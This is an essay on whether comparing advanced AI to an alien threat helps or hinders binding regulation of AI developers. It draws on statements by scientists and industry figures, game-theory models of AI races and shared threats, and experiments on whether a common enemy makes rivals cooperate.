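# Does framing AI as an external threat help or hinder governance of its developers?

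## The alien comparison and the two claims made about it

Several well-known scientists and writers compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to aliens who are on their way to Earth or have already landed. They warn that companies may soon build machines more intelligent than any human, that nobody yet knows how to keep such machines under control, and that governments have reacted far more slowly than they would to a fleet of alien spaceships. Some also hope that a shared danger might lead rival countries and companies to cooperate. Critics answer that the comparison draws attention away from the companies that build AI, because aliens have no manufacturer.

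The disagreement bears on the governance of developers, which means binding duties on the companies that build AI models: licences, safety tests, disclosure, liability for harm, or limits on what they may build. Developers are distinct from deployers, the organisations that put a model into service, such as a bank that runs a chatbot, and from users, the people who operate it. People who fear AI have good reason to keep using the alien comparison if it helps to bring such duties about, but they are working against themselves if it gets in the way. Judging whether it helps requires first looking at what people claim when they make the comparison, and they claim rather different things.

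### Who makes the comparison, and what they assert

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, published an early version of the alien comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the journalist Will Henshall's retelling in TIME, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond on its return.

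Russell uses the alien story to criticize neglect. Taken literally, though, the story leaves out developers, since nobody on Earth builds the aliens, invites them or profits from them. Henshall brings developers back in, remarking that Russell spent half a career "hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens". Russell never followed the story literally in his own politics. In March 2023 he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter asking for a pause on the largest AI experiments, a step that only developers could take. He took the response to the letter as a sign that "humanity returned to the office".

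Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks (programs, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from examples) laid the groundwork for today's systems, used the alien comparison in May 2023, when he left Google. He said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that it was as if aliens "have landed on our planet" and people had failed to notice because the aliens speak such good English. The comparison doesn't explain how they got here, but elsewhere in the same interview Hinton blamed Microsoft for forcing a market war and said that Google, which had held its chatbots back, then had no choice but to release them.

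After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, Hinton gave the alien comparison a new form. He argued that people should be as worried as if a telescope had shown them an alien invasion fleet, according to the host's summary of *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, an episode of the podcast Keen On America. An invasion fleet is an outside threat, yet by the same summary Hinton holds that we are creating these alien beings right now. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) records a July 2025 session at which he used a different comparison. He said humanity is like "someone who has a very cute tiger cub" and ought to worry about what happens when it grows up. A tiger cub is dangerous and not much like us, but it has an owner whom others can identify.

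The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses "alien" to describe a kind of mind rather than an origin in space. In *Nexus* (2024), he suggests reading AI as "alien intelligence" because these systems reach decisions and ideas in ways unlike human ones. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, seems to have meant the same thing when he called a September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind". *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the essay calls for "extreme caution". The essay also traces the technology to work at OpenAI. Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 that he and a colleague spent at the office, after early results had convinced them that they could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. In a companion post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI states more directly that people at the company "decide whether to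 scale, pause, or deploy systems".

The version of the comparison that reached the most households came a week after Pachocki's essay, in an interview Jacob Coxon gave to the American network ABC on 13 September 2026. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and had previously worked at OpenAI. ABC calls him a safety researcher; according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, he worked at both companies on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from masses of text. He likened creating superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to summoning an alien species, and found it frightening to think about an alien mind that people do not fully understand. RIA Novosti's *Экс-сотрудник Anthropic сравнил ИИ с разумом пришельца* (2026) reported the remark in Russian and Punjabi Jagran's *'ਅਸੀਂ ਕਿਸੇ ਐਲੀਅਨ ਨੂੰ ਸੱਦਾ ਦੇ ਰਹੇ ਹਾਂ'!* (2026) in Punjabi,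 and the two agree in substance.

Harari had already used the verb in 2023, when he wrote in the New York Times with the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". Years earlier, Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, had used it of a demon, in a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revives in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. Summoning only partly fits the idea of an external threat, because what is summoned is foreign but would have stayed away if nobody had called it.

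### Danger, strangeness and outside origin

The alien comparison combines three assertions about AI. The first is that AI is dangerous, in that it could do great harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which writers on the subject call existential risk. The second is that AI is strange, in that its workings, and perhaps its aims, are unlike ours. The third is that AI comes from outside, as something that happens to humanity rather than something people make.

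Being dangerous, having a strange mind and coming from outside are separate properties, and none implies the others. An asteroid on a collision course is dangerous and comes from outside, but it has no mind. An octopus has a very strange mind and threatens almost nobody. A badly built bridge is dangerous but familiar, and it was built by an identifiable contractor. So a person can accept that AI is dangerous and strange but deny that it comes from outside as an invasion does, which is the similarity that matters for law.

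The versions differ on outside origin. Russell's aliens arrive on their own, while Coxon's come because someone summons them. Hinton's fleet also arrives, but he adds that we are creating it, which shifts the image from arrival toward construction. Krattenmaker (2026) goes as far in that direction as the image allows, writing in *The alien invasion of our own making*, "We created the aliens ourselves".

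Even the statement "we are building aliens" doesn't say who is building them. Most of the people covered by "we" have built nothing of the kind, and a reader may conclude that humanity at large is at fault, which for legal purposes is close to concluding that nobody is. Coxon did name the builders in the post announcing his resignation, quoted in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), where he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within a week of that post, he also described the same danger as coming from an alien species.

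External-threat framing here means describing AI as something that comes at humanity from outside, as arriving aliens would, rather than as a product someone makes. Russell's email is a clear example. Harari's "alien intelligence" doesn't fit this definition, at least as he explains it, but a listener who hears only the phrase may well picture aliens from space.

### The hope that aliens would unite us

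The idea that an alien threat would end human quarrels predates worries about chatbots. Its most famous advocate was Ronald Reagan. At the Geneva summit in November 1985, he asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev recalled in 2009 that he had said yes without hesitation and that Reagan had promised the same in return. A few weeks after the summit, Reagan told pupils at a Maryland high school how much easier the talks would have been under a threat from another planet. In September 1987, he told the United Nations General Assembly, "I occasionally think how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if the world faced an alien threat.

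People who quote the speech usually stop there. Reagan went on to ask whether an alien force was not already among us. He meant war, a threat that people create themselves. That December he and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, which their own governments had built and aimed. The treaty proves little about whether an alien threat would unite rivals, but it does show that rivals can reach an agreement about a danger they created without facing an outside threat.

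Reagan's remark is an informal statement of the common-enemy effect, the finding or hypothesis that a shared threat increases cooperation. The effect could occur within a group (citizens rally, neighbours help each other) or between groups that were previously rivals. His version requires cooperation between rivals, since Americans and Soviets would have to treat each other as allies. The AI version also requires this, with the United States and China, or OpenAI and Anthropic, as the rivals.

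Hinton has made the argument for AI in nearly the same terms. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Sara Brown reports a May 2023 conference talk in which he saw one reason for hope. A danger to humanity's existence puts everyone "in the same boat", he argued, so working together to prevent it should be possible. But in the same talk he called it naive to expect a halt, because companies compete and so do countries, and he told The Spectator that there was no chance whatever of a pause, since China would not join one. By 2025, according to Digital Watch, he was urging the two countries to collaborate on research into the existential threat, which would require much less of them than stopping.

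### The two claims, in a form that evidence can test

The cooperation claim is that external-threat framing makes people, companies or states more willing to work together on limiting AI. Testing it requires comparing that framing with another description of the same danger. For example, one group could read, "Within ten years an intelligence greater than ours will arrive on Earth," while another reads, "Within ten years a handful of companies will finish building an intelligence greater than ours." Both messages describe the same danger and are equally strange, so if the first group is more willing to cooperate, that is evidence for the claim. If a researcher instead compares the first message with no message at all, any difference may come from the danger alone, and a warning about careless companies might have worked just as well.

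Even in the careful design, part of any difference between the two groups may come from what readers think they can prevent, because an alien arrival sounds unstoppable, whereas a company can stop building. The threat's origin should also matter to the rivals themselves, for the formal reason that nobody earns money or power by bringing an asteroid closer.

The concealment claim is that external-threat framing draws attention and blame away from those who build AI. In communication research, framing usually means what Robert Entman described in *Framing* (1993): selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, to promote a particular definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. When AI is framed as an alien, the problem is an invasion, the aliens are the cause and are to blame, and the remedy is defence. When AI is framed as a product, the problem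 is that the product is unsafe, a firm is the cause, and the remedy is regulation or a lawsuit.

The concealment claim thus predicts a change in how people attribute responsibility, which includes their judgments of who caused a harm, who is to blame for it, and who should pay or act. These judgments can differ. When a dog bites a postman, for example, the owner pays for the injury the dog caused. Someone might likewise blame an AI system for a harm and still want its developer to pay, in which case the alien image would have shifted blame without much reducing the developer's liability.

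Some critics object to more than the alien comparison. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry itself imposed the extinction story. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. These criticisms are about danger and inevitability, and do not depend on the alien comparison.

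The two claims concern different outcomes, so both could be true. Suppose the US and China, alarmed by talk of an alien mind, jointly funded an institute for making AI benevolent, which is roughly what Hinton proposes. Cooperation would increase, but developers would have no new duties. Concealing the developers' role might even make the cooperation possible, because governments and firms sign more readily when an agreement accuses none of them. It could also make the cooperation ineffective, since an agreement that doesn't name developers can't bind them. Whether the framing helps or hinders governance of developers therefore depends on the size of each effect and on whether the resulting cooperation covers the companies.

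### What would count as evidence

| Outcome | What to measure | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between states | Treaties, mutual inspections, joint bodies with money behind them | Cooperation |
| Cooperation between companies | Commitments to slow down or to test, in a form that outsiders can check | Cooperation |
| Cooperation among citizens | Money that people give up for a common defence in an experiment; support for international agreements | Cooperation |
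| Blame on developers | The share of blame or compensation that people assign to the developer, as against the machine, the deployer or the user | Concealment |
| Support for binding duties | Answers to survey questions about licences, tests and liability; votes and petitions | Both |
| Laws | Statutes that bind developers, and their enforcement | Both |

These outcomes differ in how much they demand of the people who produce them and in how easily anyone can trace their causes. Agreeing with a survey question demands almost nothing, but a researcher can isolate the effect of a single sentence by varying it. Passing a statute demands a great deal, and its causes are many. Promises by companies fall somewhere between. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators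 access like that of employees, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026). Their statements are evidence that they are willing to cooperate, but they would have to actually slow down to show that they are cooperating. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had made a related point about Pachocki's essay in a post quoted by Tech Times UK, arguing that a company that wants others in the industry to act with it should share "far more information" about what alarms it.

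The order of events suggests that the alien comparison did not prompt Amodei's and Altman's statements, although they appeared in the same few days as Coxon's warning. Amodei published his letter on the Saturday, and Coxon made his remark about summoning an alien species on the Sunday. The resignation post, which accused two companies by name, had set off the uproar earlier in the week.

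## What game theory says about shared threats

The hope that a common danger will unite rivals rests partly on a claim about incentives, which theorists can test with pencil and paper. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A theorist lists what each player can do, assigns payoffs to every combination of choices, and looks for stable combinations, called Nash equilibria, in which no player could gain by switching alone.

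Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory, in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal gives each suspect a better result whatever the other does, so both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. People who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task, tend to see the race this way. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate that view with scores before arguing against it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the side that held back gets 0.

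In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares catches nothing. Both prefer the stag, so neither has any reason to desert a partner who is sure to turn up. But a hunter who doubts that their partner will cooperate will hunt hares instead. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and a worse one in which both hunt hares.

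The kind of agreement that could work depends on which game the rivals are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep its promise as long as the other does, so they most need a way to check on each other.

### Floods and enemies

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012) showed in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* that whether a shared danger puts people in a stag hunt depends largely on whether the danger can choose its target.

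In the model, two defenders share a resource, such as farmland behind a sea wall that they each maintain part of. Each decides whether to pay for defence, and then an attack strikes one of them. The resource survives if that defender has paid; otherwise both lose all of it. Suppose the resource is worth 10 and defence costs 6.

Suppose the attack is a flood, equally likely to strike either of two stretches of wall. The resource is worth 10 to each defender, and defending a stretch costs 6. If both defend, each ends up with 4. If one stops, that defender still keeps the resource when the flood strikes the other stretch, which happens half the time, for an expected gain of 5. The one who keeps defending can expect 5 minus 6, a loss of 1. Each does better by stopping whatever the other does, so neither defends and both get nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever defence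 costs more than half of what the resource is worth but less than the whole. The problem is worse in larger groups. With ten defenders, each covers only a tenth of the risk, so free-riding is the better choice as soon as defence costs more than a tenth of the resource's value.

The game changes if the flood is replaced by an enemy who can see who has paid and attacks wherever someone has not. If both defenders pay, an attack would be pointless and each gets 4, as before. A defender who stops paying attracts the attack and gets 0. Paying is now the better choice for a defender who expects the other to pay, which makes the game a stag hunt. De Jaegher and Hoyer write that the enemy is "punishing defectors and thereby enforcing cooperation". The defenders are as selfish as before. Their cooperation is not assured, because a defender who pays alone loses 6 for nothing. Each will pay only if they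 think the other is more than 60 percent likely to pay.

De Jaegher's (2021) review, *Common-Enemy Effects*, describes one family of models in which a threat raises cooperation by making each player's effort more critical. An enemy that targets gaps in the defence fits that description well, because a single missing defence becomes fatal, whereas a flood often misses the gap.

The enemy can unite the defenders because it can observe and choose, not because it comes from outside. An asteroid comes from outside, but costly defences against it would leave the players in the prisoner's dilemma, while a saboteur employed by the defenders would put them in the stag hunt. Of the claims that the alien comparison combines, the closest to this result is therefore that AI has a mind, which could search for weak points whether the system was built in California or came from another star.

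De Jaegher and Hoyer consider a government that cares only about its citizens' total welfare and knows whether they face a flood or an enemy, while the citizens do not. If citizens believed whatever it announced, it would always announce an enemy, since that is the only danger they can unite against. Citizens can work this out, so they ignore the announcement and rely on their own estimate of the odds. They can still cooperate if they think an enemy is likely enough, which with the numbers above means a chance of more than 20 percent. In that case, a benevolent government may prefer not to reveal that the threat is natural. If citizens put the chance lower, they won't defend themselves even when the enemy is real, and the government needs hard evidence to persuade them.

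This is the closest the theory comes to supporting the description of AI as an invader. It applies only when the audience cannot tell what it is facing and nobody in the audience is producing the danger.

### When a common enemy makes things worse

De Jaegher and Hoyer also found conditions under which an enemy does no good or does harm, such as when defence costs little. Suppose defence costs 3 instead of 6. Against a flood, each player will now defend regardless of what the other does, because halving the risk to a resource worth 10 is worth 5. Against an enemy who targets gaps, defending alone is still useless, so both players may end up with no defence. Their example is a street of adjoining houses, where a cheap fire alarm is worth buying against accidental fires even if no neighbour has one, but a lone alarm is pointless against an arsonist who looks for houses without alarms.

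De Jaegher and Hoyer describe inaction as the safer choice for players facing an enemy, even when defence has a low cost, but their own payoffs don't support this in the low-cost case. At a cost of 3, a player should defend even if it thinks the other player is only 30 percent likely to do so. The enemy can still leave people worse off than a flood would, but less reliably than De Jaegher and Hoyer suggest.

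An enemy can also push people into defending too much when each person's defences mostly protect only that person. If every other house has a burglar alarm, the last household has to buy one too, even though burglary may be too rare to justify the expense for anyone. When one player's defences largely protect everyone, an enemy can discourage defence. If a missile shield over one country also mostly covers its neighbour, one of them may build it against meteorites. But a lone shield protects less against an attacker who aims at whichever country has no shield, and if shields are expensive, neither country builds one.

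Later work narrows the effect further. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) finds that an intelligent attacker changes the defenders' behaviour only if they move first and visibly, and if the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. Even then, the attacker can make joint defence more or less likely, depending on the payoffs. In *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action* (De Jaegher, 2022), contributors to a common project likewise gain from an adversary who sabotages the smallest contribution only if their efforts depend on one another strongly enough.

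AI may well meet that condition. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, then every developer's caution is necessary, like every stretch of the sea wall. But AI developers earn something from building AI, while the defenders in these models earn nothing from the flood or the enemy.

### A threat the players make themselves

The numbers here are only illustrative. In the first case, two sides face an outside attacker. A side loses 3 by defending, and each side also loses 10 unless both defend. If both defend, each loses 3. If only one defends, it loses 13 and the other loses 10. If neither defends, each loses 10. This is the stag hunt again, with a small loss from defending.

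In the next game, the players create the threat themselves. A player who races gains 7 but reduces every player's payoff by 5, including their own. A player who holds back gains nothing. The table gives the payoffs for this race and for three variations of it.

| Version of the race | Both hold back | One races (racer, other side) | Both race | Better choice, whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
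| Each racer costs everyone 5 | 0 each | 2, −5 | −3 each | Race |
| The same, with a penalty of 3 on racing | 0 each | −1, −5 | −6 each | Hold back |
| Each racer costs everyone 8 | 0 each | −1, −8 | −9 each | Hold back |
| A loss of 10 arrives whatever anyone does | −10 each | −3, −10 | −3 each | Race |

The basic race is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings a side a benefit of 7 and a harm of 5, so each side gains 2 by racing, whatever the other does. But each side's racing also harms the other by 5, so both race and lose 3 each, when they would have broken even if neither had raced.

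A penalty of 3 outweighs the gain of 2 from racing and stops the race. A law or a treaty with inspections could impose it. Fear works equally well in this game. If the players come to believe that each racer lowers everyone's payoff by 8, they expect to lose 1 on balance by racing, so both hold back without any law. In this respect, the theory supports people who warn that AI is dangerous.

In the last version, the players believe that they will lose 10 whatever they do. They race, even though the fear of losing 8 was enough to stop them before. Holding back would no longer spare them any of the damage, so racing is worth the full 7. The penalty of 3 is now too small to stop them, and it would have to be above 7 to work. The players would also have no reason to agree to such a penalty, because they lose 3 each if both race and 10 each if both hold back.

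In these games, the shared loss gives a player a reason to hold back only if holding back can reduce that loss. A threat's external origin adds nothing to this incentive, and a player who takes that origin to mean the loss is inevitable has no reason left to hold back.

Someone who uses the alien comparison could fairly reply that people who spot an invasion fleet prepare for it rather than give up. If they prepare a joint defence, the players are back in the stag hunt with the outside attacker. But if they think defending against superior machines requires building superior machines of their own, preparing is the same activity as racing.

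### Models of a race or a moratorium

Whether the real AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is disputed. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recounts an October 2026 meeting about AI systems that design their own successors. One view was that each company or country would be better off starting the process, although all would be better off if nobody did. Other participants said the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model.

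*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the simplest formal treatment. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, while a slower country has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating against a rival who keeps to the normal pace raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). When this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so a loss of 1 produces the dilemma and a loss of 3 allows stable restraint.

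But if a country expects its rival to accelerate, it incurs c whatever it does. However large c is, it doesn't affect the country's choice, so the country accelerates too. This is the same case as the last row of the table, with a rival in place of the aliens. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

They also assume that one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI, yet restraint can still be stable in their model. So believing that AGI will arrive doesn't have to undermine cooperation, but believing that the harm is inevitable however carefully anyone proceeds does.

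Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between racing to superintelligence and joining a moratorium. They assume racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and measure the harm of catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty, their formulas produce a race when the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. To pause, a state that expects its rival to race must therefore fear catastrophe more than five times as much as one that expects its rival to pause. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states are unequal,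 the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives a rule that is easier to remember. In its model, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the probability that a new superintelligence destroys its makers exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a probability above 10 percent is enough. The rule doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival, but Roussel and colleagues' formulas do. This is because in the post's model nothing happens if both sides stop, while in theirs somebody still wins after a pause, only more safely, so a state that pauses may still lose to its rival.

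Other work reaches similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma because, they argue, the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that a country can influence its opponent's behavior. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

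The closest model for companies is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms continuously adjust their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is a race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium and the firms keep to a safer pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Patience and faster safety research both favour restraint. Secrecy discourages it, because a firm that can hide its newest systems for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

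In all these models, players have more reason to hold back when they believe the danger is greater, and the danger comes from their own decisions to race. The models therefore support the message that AI is dangerous, but not the idea that the danger comes from outside.

### Payoffs and people

None of these models covers how comparing AI to aliens might change beliefs about its risks. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor that chooses once, and they take the cost of catastrophe as given. They acknowledge that elections can reward politicians for choices that hurt the country in the long run, and that two states may hold different beliefs about the cost. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way.

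It is also hard to say how real governments weigh the cost of losing control against the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing among other evidence a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. But such a poll can't show whether anyone, let alone a government, puts the cost at 1, 5 or 10 times the value of winning. They may be right that the perceived cost is rising, but the moratorium depends on how high it is.

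People also respond to things the payoffs leave out. De Jaegher and Hoyer acknowledge laboratory experiments in which competition between groups raised cooperation although the incentives had not changed. Position in a race may also matter, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates. In that experiment's game, unsafe development pays better in every round. If there were no risk of losing everything, two players who are always unsafe would earn 68 each over the whole race, against 59 each for two who are always safe. Once that risk passes about 13 percent, two safe players do better. The follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model also races until it catches up, but only for profit, whereas a human player who has fallen behind may simply hate to lose.

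## Experiments on whether a common threat unites people

Psychologists have looked for the common-enemy effect since the late 1940s. The best-known evidence comes from three summer camps run by Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-born social psychologist. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, he held one in Connecticut in 1949, one in New York State in 1953, and the last and most famous at Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The campers were boys of about eleven or twelve who had never met, and Sherif did not tell them they were being studied.

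### What reconciled the boys

In each of his camps, Sherif let two groups of boys form, set them against each other in contests that only one group could win, and then tried to reconcile them. In 1949 he did this by uniting them against a common enemy, another group. The method worked, but he left it out at Robbers Cave because, as he explained in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958), uniting some groups against others "means larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". The evidence that a common enemy unites people therefore comes from the 1949 camp, not from Robbers Cave.

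Sherif replaced the enemy with what he called superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. He first tried simply bringing the two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, into contact. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes seven such occasions, including meals, a film show and a Fourth of July firecracker session. During them, the boys traded insults and threw mashed potatoes.

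Then the camp's drinking water began to run out, and both groups had to help find the fault. Later they pooled their money to get a film they all wanted to see, and worked together on the vehicle meant to fetch their food. The hostility faded over the course of these tasks. The share of friendship choices that went to boys in the other group rose from almost nothing to 23 percent in one group and reached 36 percent in the other. The harshest ratings, such as calling everyone in the other group "stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 percent of the total in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other.

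The water shortage was a common danger that, as far as the boys knew, no enemy had caused. In fact the staff had shut the valve on the water tank, put two boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tap, and then told the boys that there seemed to be some trouble with the water system. Sherif's plan for the camp required this secrecy because he did not want the boys to trace either their quarrels or their shared problems to the staff. The episode gives some support to each of the two claims about the alien comparison, because a common danger helped rivals to cooperate while the people who had created it stayed out of sight. Sherif did not test whether the boys would have cooperated less if they had known that the staff caused the shortage.

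A single camp with two groups is weak evidence. Sherif's significance tests treat the boys' answers as independent, although boys who live together copy one another. He also had no comparison camp in which the staff left the quarrel alone, though the seven failed contacts between the groups suggest that the hostility would not have soon faded on its own.

### The staff as a third group

Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer, went through Sherif's records and interviewed some of the former campers and staff. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) reports that the adults intervened repeatedly. In both 1953 and 1954, they inflated one team's scores to increase the rivalry. When a winning team in 1953 congratulated its opponents, a senior counsellor called the winners "soft", and some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. At Robbers Cave, the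 staff supplied the matches for burning a flag. They also let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the Eagles would want to go home if they lost.

According to Australian Book Review, Perry's later book about the camps, *The Lost Boys*, argues that these interventions made Robbers Cave a biased attempt to confirm Sherif's hypotheses. The criticism weakens his account of how the boys became hostile more than his account of how they reconciled, but it affects both. Reicher and Haslam (2014) observe in *Camps, conflict and collectivism* that adults who did nothing about fights were signalling that fighting was acceptable. When the same adults began to arrange joint tasks, the boys may have understood that the fighting was supposed to stop.

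*Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (Perry, 2018) sets out the limits of Perry's own evidence. She could speak only to the men she found who were willing to talk, many of them remembered little, and she recreated some scenes in the book from partial records. But O. J. Harvey, who organised the 1954 camp, told her himself that the tournament was fixed, so that claim does not depend on childhood memories.

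The 1953 camp is little known, but it matters for AI because the boys there found out who was behind their troubles. Sherif abandoned it before the reconciliation stage and never wrote it up in detail. Reicher and Haslam rely on unpublished notes by Herbert Kelman, who was involved. By his account, the harder the staff tried to provoke a conflict, the more the boys suspected that the staff were the real out-group, and this suspicion drew the boys together. Perry adds that a boy found a staff notebook of observations about the groups, which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment in which the boys were expected to fight.

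A common opponent did unite these rivals, and that opponent was the party with power over them. This is a good illustration for critics of the alien comparison, because it suggests that naming the people responsible can unite a public as well as an invader can. But it was a single unplanned episode, and nobody measured it. The boys had also mixed freely before the staff divided them, and some resented losing their new friends, so they may have been easier to unite than real rivals.

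### A rival or bad luck

The cooperation claim should be tested by keeping the danger the same and changing only its description, and a modern laboratory experiment comes much closer to doing this. For *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) put 120 people in Canada into 40 groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, players received an allowance and chose how much of it to put into a group fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and shared it equally, so each dollar contributed returned 50 cents to every player in the group, including the contributor.

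The group also faced a risk of failing, which varied from round to round. Failure wiped out everyone's earnings for that round and the one before, and each dollar in the fund lowered the risk by half a percentage point. All the players read that they were co-owners of a business. Half the groups read that the danger was bankruptcy in an uncertain economy, and the rest read that it was losing out to rival businesses. Fewer than 6 percent of the words in the instructions differed between the two versions, and the odds and payoffs were identical.

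Players who read about rivals contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money. This was a substantial effect for a change in wording, roughly equal to that of a 31-point increase in the perceived risk of failure. The effect shrank as the danger grew, though the evidence for this is borderline, and both kinds of group contributed about equally when the danger was near its highest. Barclay and Benard explain this by saying that "dead is dead". They think this may also explain why an earlier experiment by Jordan, Jordan and Rand found no difference between rival groups and impersonal hurdles.

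An alien invader resembles a rival business more than a bad economy because it has aims, so comparing AI to one might win some extra cooperation at moderate levels of danger. But people who make this comparison are usually talking about human extinction, and when the danger was high, its source made little difference. The wording that worked in the experiment also named companies. A warning that a few reckless firms are endangering everyone gives people an opponent just as a warning about aliens does, and Barclay and Benard's results give no reason to prefer the alien warning.

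Their experiment also let players exaggerate the danger. One member of each group held a higher rank, which brought an allowance of 80 lab dollars instead of 50, but could lose that rank to the others. Before each round, any player could pay to raise or lower the danger level that the group would see, without changing the real danger. Players of both ranks mostly paid to raise the displayed level. High-ranking players spent a larger share of their allowance on exaggeration than the others did when the danger came from rivals, but not when it was impersonal. The statistical evidence for that contrast is again borderline.

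Exaggerating the danger was profitable for high-ranking players. Such a player spent an average of 1.50 per round on exaggeration, which made the danger look 7.5 points worse and drew about 1.80 in extra contributions from the other two players. Only 0.90 of this went directly to the exaggerator. The rest of the return came from a lower risk of failure, which is worth a lot to the player with the most to lose.

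### A threat to us or a threat to me

The same danger can also lower cooperation. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, argue that people help their group when they think the group is in danger, but look after themselves when they think they are personally in danger. Their evidence comes from experiments on two games, each a version of the prisoner's dilemma for groups of three.

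In the peaceful version of the game, a player can keep some money or give it up to benefit the group. In the conflict version there are two groups, and each contribution also takes money from the other group. Earlier researchers had found contributions of about 27 percent in peace and 55 percent in conflict. Weisel and Zultan suspected that the instructions had affected these results, because the conflict was explained as a comparison between the two groups' totals. In one condition they kept that explanation, and players generally inclined to help others contributed 33 percent in peace and 55 percent in conflict. In the other condition, they described the same payoffs as gains and losses to the individual player, and contributions were 61 percent in peace and 31 percent in conflict.

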